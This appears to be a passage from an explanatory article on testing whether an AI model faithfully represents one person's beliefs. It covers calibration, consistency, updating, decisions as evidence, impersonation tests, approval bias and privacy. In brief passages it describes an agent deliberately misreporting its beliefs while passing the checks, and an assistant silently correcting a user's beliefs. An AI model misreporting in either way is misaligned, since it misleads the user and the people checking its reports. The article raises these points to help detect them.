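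Ordinary language models were even more overconfident. The researchers had each of 31 models answer 20 times as the same person and treated the spread of answers as a forecast. These forecasts had errors 41% to 104% higher than the baseline's, mainly because the models kept giving nearly the same answer. If Ana's assistant gives 0.70 every time someone asks, that isn't evidence that it is right about her.

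The regression's small improvement suggests that the 11 facts are weak predictors of how someone will answer these statements. The study therefore can't tell us how well the models would do with Ana's messages or earlier answers. Its results also show why a test should include a baseline and a proper score, since a full set of probabilities can look much better informed than it is.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared how closely samples simulated by successive releases of ordinary models resembled the human sample. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor in 8 of 10 product lines, and in 5 of them the drop was larger than chance would explain. Whoever runs Ana's assistant should repeat the test after changing the model, even if the new one is more capable overall.

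### Do the estimates fit together?

An assistant might get most of Ana's credences roughly right and still combine them in a way she wouldn't. Suppose it reports that she gives rain a probability of 0.70, a good crowd 0.40 if it rains and a good crowd 0.90 if it stays dry. Together these imply that her credence in a good crowd is

0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.55.

If the assistant instead reports 0.75, its estimates are inconsistent with each other. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on four models' own beliefs about medical diagnoses. The models' probabilities were usually much less consistent than those of a statistical predictor trained on the real frequencies.

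An assistant that represents Ana should reproduce any inconsistencies in her beliefs. If she really gives a good crowd a probability of 0.75, the assistant should too, even if that conflicts with her other estimates. Researchers should ask both of them the same questions and compare how far each set of probabilities is from adding up. If the assistant's estimates always add up, it may have corrected her beliefs without disclosing it.

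Reversing the wording of a question is another simple check. In the Lithuanian survey, people's average answer to the statement "I usually resist new ideas" was 1.86 out of 5, while one model's average prediction was 3.86. That model treated most negative statements as if they were positive. An assistant with the same fault could report Ana's credence in rain when someone asks for her credence in dry weather.

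### Do they change when she does?

To test updating, researchers could choose a real news item, such as a council report on road closures, and decide at random whether Ana sees it and whether the assistant does.

| Who sees the report | What a faithful assistant does |
|---|---|
| Ana and the assistant, which knows she has seen it | Moves its estimate as far as she moves |
| Only the assistant, which knows she hasn't seen it | Leaves its estimate alone |
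| Only Ana | Can't follow her, so its range should allow for news it may have missed |

In the first case, the score should compare the assistant's predicted change with her actual change, and with a prediction of no change. The second case tests whether the news affects the assistant's account of someone who hasn't heard it. Pohl and colleagues ran an experiment on people's attitudes that resembles the first case, but the full design is a proposal.

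### Do her choices reveal more than her number?

All of these comparisons treat the number Ana reports as her credence. There is a way to test that assumption using what she does.

Suppose a stallholder says rain is 70% likely before each of 40 fairs. She moves her stall under the awning at 20 of them, and it rains at 18. She leaves it in the open at the other 20, and it rains at 10. It rained at 28 of the 40 fairs, or 70%, so her forecasts look calibrated. Yet someone who watched her stall could have predicted the rain better than someone who only heard her forecasts. She seems to have been responding to something, perhaps the look of the sky, that her forecasts didn't reflect.

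If her number had summed up everything she believed about the rain, her choice would have revealed nothing more about the rain. Statisticians would then call the number sufficient. Yamin and colleagues show that this follows for a broad class of roughly rational decision-makers, including those who sometimes choose at random. The researchers don't need to know what the person wants, but they do have to assume that the person's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome.

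Yamin and colleagues tested four models on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it received the same information and decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. The researchers trained a statistical predictor of who actually had the condition, first using the model's probability alone and then using both the probability and the decision.

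In one statistical test, the decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though often only a little. Adding the decision reduced the predictor's error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout.

Someone who picked both their numbers and their actions at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also require choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. If Ana says 90%, she should move her stall at least as often as when she says 60%. The models clearly met this second condition in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one. An agent could still pass both tests while deliberately and skilfully misreporting its beliefs.

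It would be harder to run the test on a person:

- Ana would have to make many similar decisions whose outcomes researchers can observe.
- The stakes would have to stay the same. If she moves her stall only when she is selling cakes, and sells them mostly in the rainy season, her choices could predict rain for reasons unrelated to her belief.
- Asking for her number mustn't affect her choice. A model can answer in two conversations with no memory of each other, but Ana may move her stall because she has just told someone that rain is likely. Researchers could mix the question in with many others, or vary whether they ask before or after she decides.
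- They would have to allow for rounding, since her choices may reflect a more exact belief than the number she gives.

Researchers could test the assistant by replacing Ana's number with the assistant's estimate. If her choices then add more information about the rain to the estimate than they did to her own number, the estimate is missing something she believes.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* infers one belief from many responses, a method that doesn't require knowing whether it rained. Ana could answer a few questions about probabilities and a few about bets. If a single probability inferred from half of her answers predicts the other half well, it is a reasonable target for her assistant.

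### Why imitation and approval are weaker evidence

An older way to test a model of a person is to see whether people can tell its answers from the person's. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. For each question, 425 people tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. The 25 who were experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

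The experiment showed that even a fairly early language model could write plausible imitations of Dennett's answers. But he might have rejected a plausible answer, and nobody asked how confident he was in any of his claims.

Newer experiments have used private messages and people who know the author. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which someone chats with a friend and an impersonator and has to work out which is which. In groups of three people who knew one another well, the guesser was right in 17 of 30 rounds, about what chance would give. Guessers mostly relied on vocabulary, typing habits and signs of traits such as conscientiousness. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, but the topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, gave them little reason to.

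Wellyanto and colleagues then built an AI impersonator of one of the researchers. Friends picked it over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real person over it in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. An assistant could also do well in this test by copying Ana's spelling mistakes, even if it misstated all her credences.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a volunteer using about ten years of messages. Further training on the messages helped the model match the volunteer's everyday style, while searching them for relevant passages helped more with opinions and preferences. Strangers found some of the simulated answers more convincing than the volunteer's own, but seven acquaintances chose the real answers most often. How convincing a simulation seems therefore depends partly on how well the judge knows the person, and even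 Ana's friends may not know how likely she thinks rain is.

Ana is a better judge of her own beliefs than her friends are, but her approval is still an imperfect test of faithfulness. Fell's participants approved of agents that misrepresented them. Fell also cites a review of the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves when they would fit almost anyone. For example, all four organisers could approve of "You think rain is fairly likely, but you're keeping an open mind."

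Researchers can test how strongly a person's approval indicates accuracy by including some wrong answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked people to choose between two texts, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Researchers could similarly show Ana a mix of the assistant's real estimates and altered ones, and explain the deception afterwards. If she accepted 90% of the accurate estimates and 80% of those off by 0.20, her approval would multiply the odds that an estimate is accurate by only 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1. If she accepted just 10% of those off by 0.20, her approval would multiply the odds by 9.

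### Leaked answers, sample size and privacy

A model can pass a test because it has already seen the answers. Survey responses may be in its training data, and Ana's credence may appear in a message that she or someone else sent. Researchers can check for training data contamination by using data released after the model was trained, as Huang and colleagues did, but new questions are safer. They should also search Ana's records for each question before the test and turn off the assistant's web access if she can't look things up either.

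Small samples can make a test almost uninformative. When friends pick the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. For credences, suppose the assistant's absolute error averages 0.02 less than a baseline's, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. After 225 questions, which might be more than Ana answers in a year, the standard error is 0.15/√225 = 0.01, so the advantage is just large enough to distinguish from chance.

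Researchers can pool many people's answers to test whether the method works on average, but this doesn't show whether it works for a particular person. A person's answers also aren't independent of one another. Fifty questions about Saturday's weather mostly test whether the model represents one belief correctly, so the questions should cover different subjects.

The richest records also involve other people. The archive behind Wellyanto and colleagues' impersonator contained 434,085 messages exchanged with 2,949 people, and the researcher had written only 39% of them. The team removed names and sensitive conversations, let only that researcher see the raw messages, and destroyed the processed archive at the end. These steps protected the other people but made the experiment impossible to repeat. As a compromise, researchers could run the test on the person's own device and publish only the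 questions and scores.

A successful test creates a privacy problem, because an assistant that can accurately estimate what Ana thinks about her sister's marriage could reveal something she has never told anyone. Ana should be able to exclude topics before the test starts, and the test shouldn't penalize the assistant for declining to answer questions about them.
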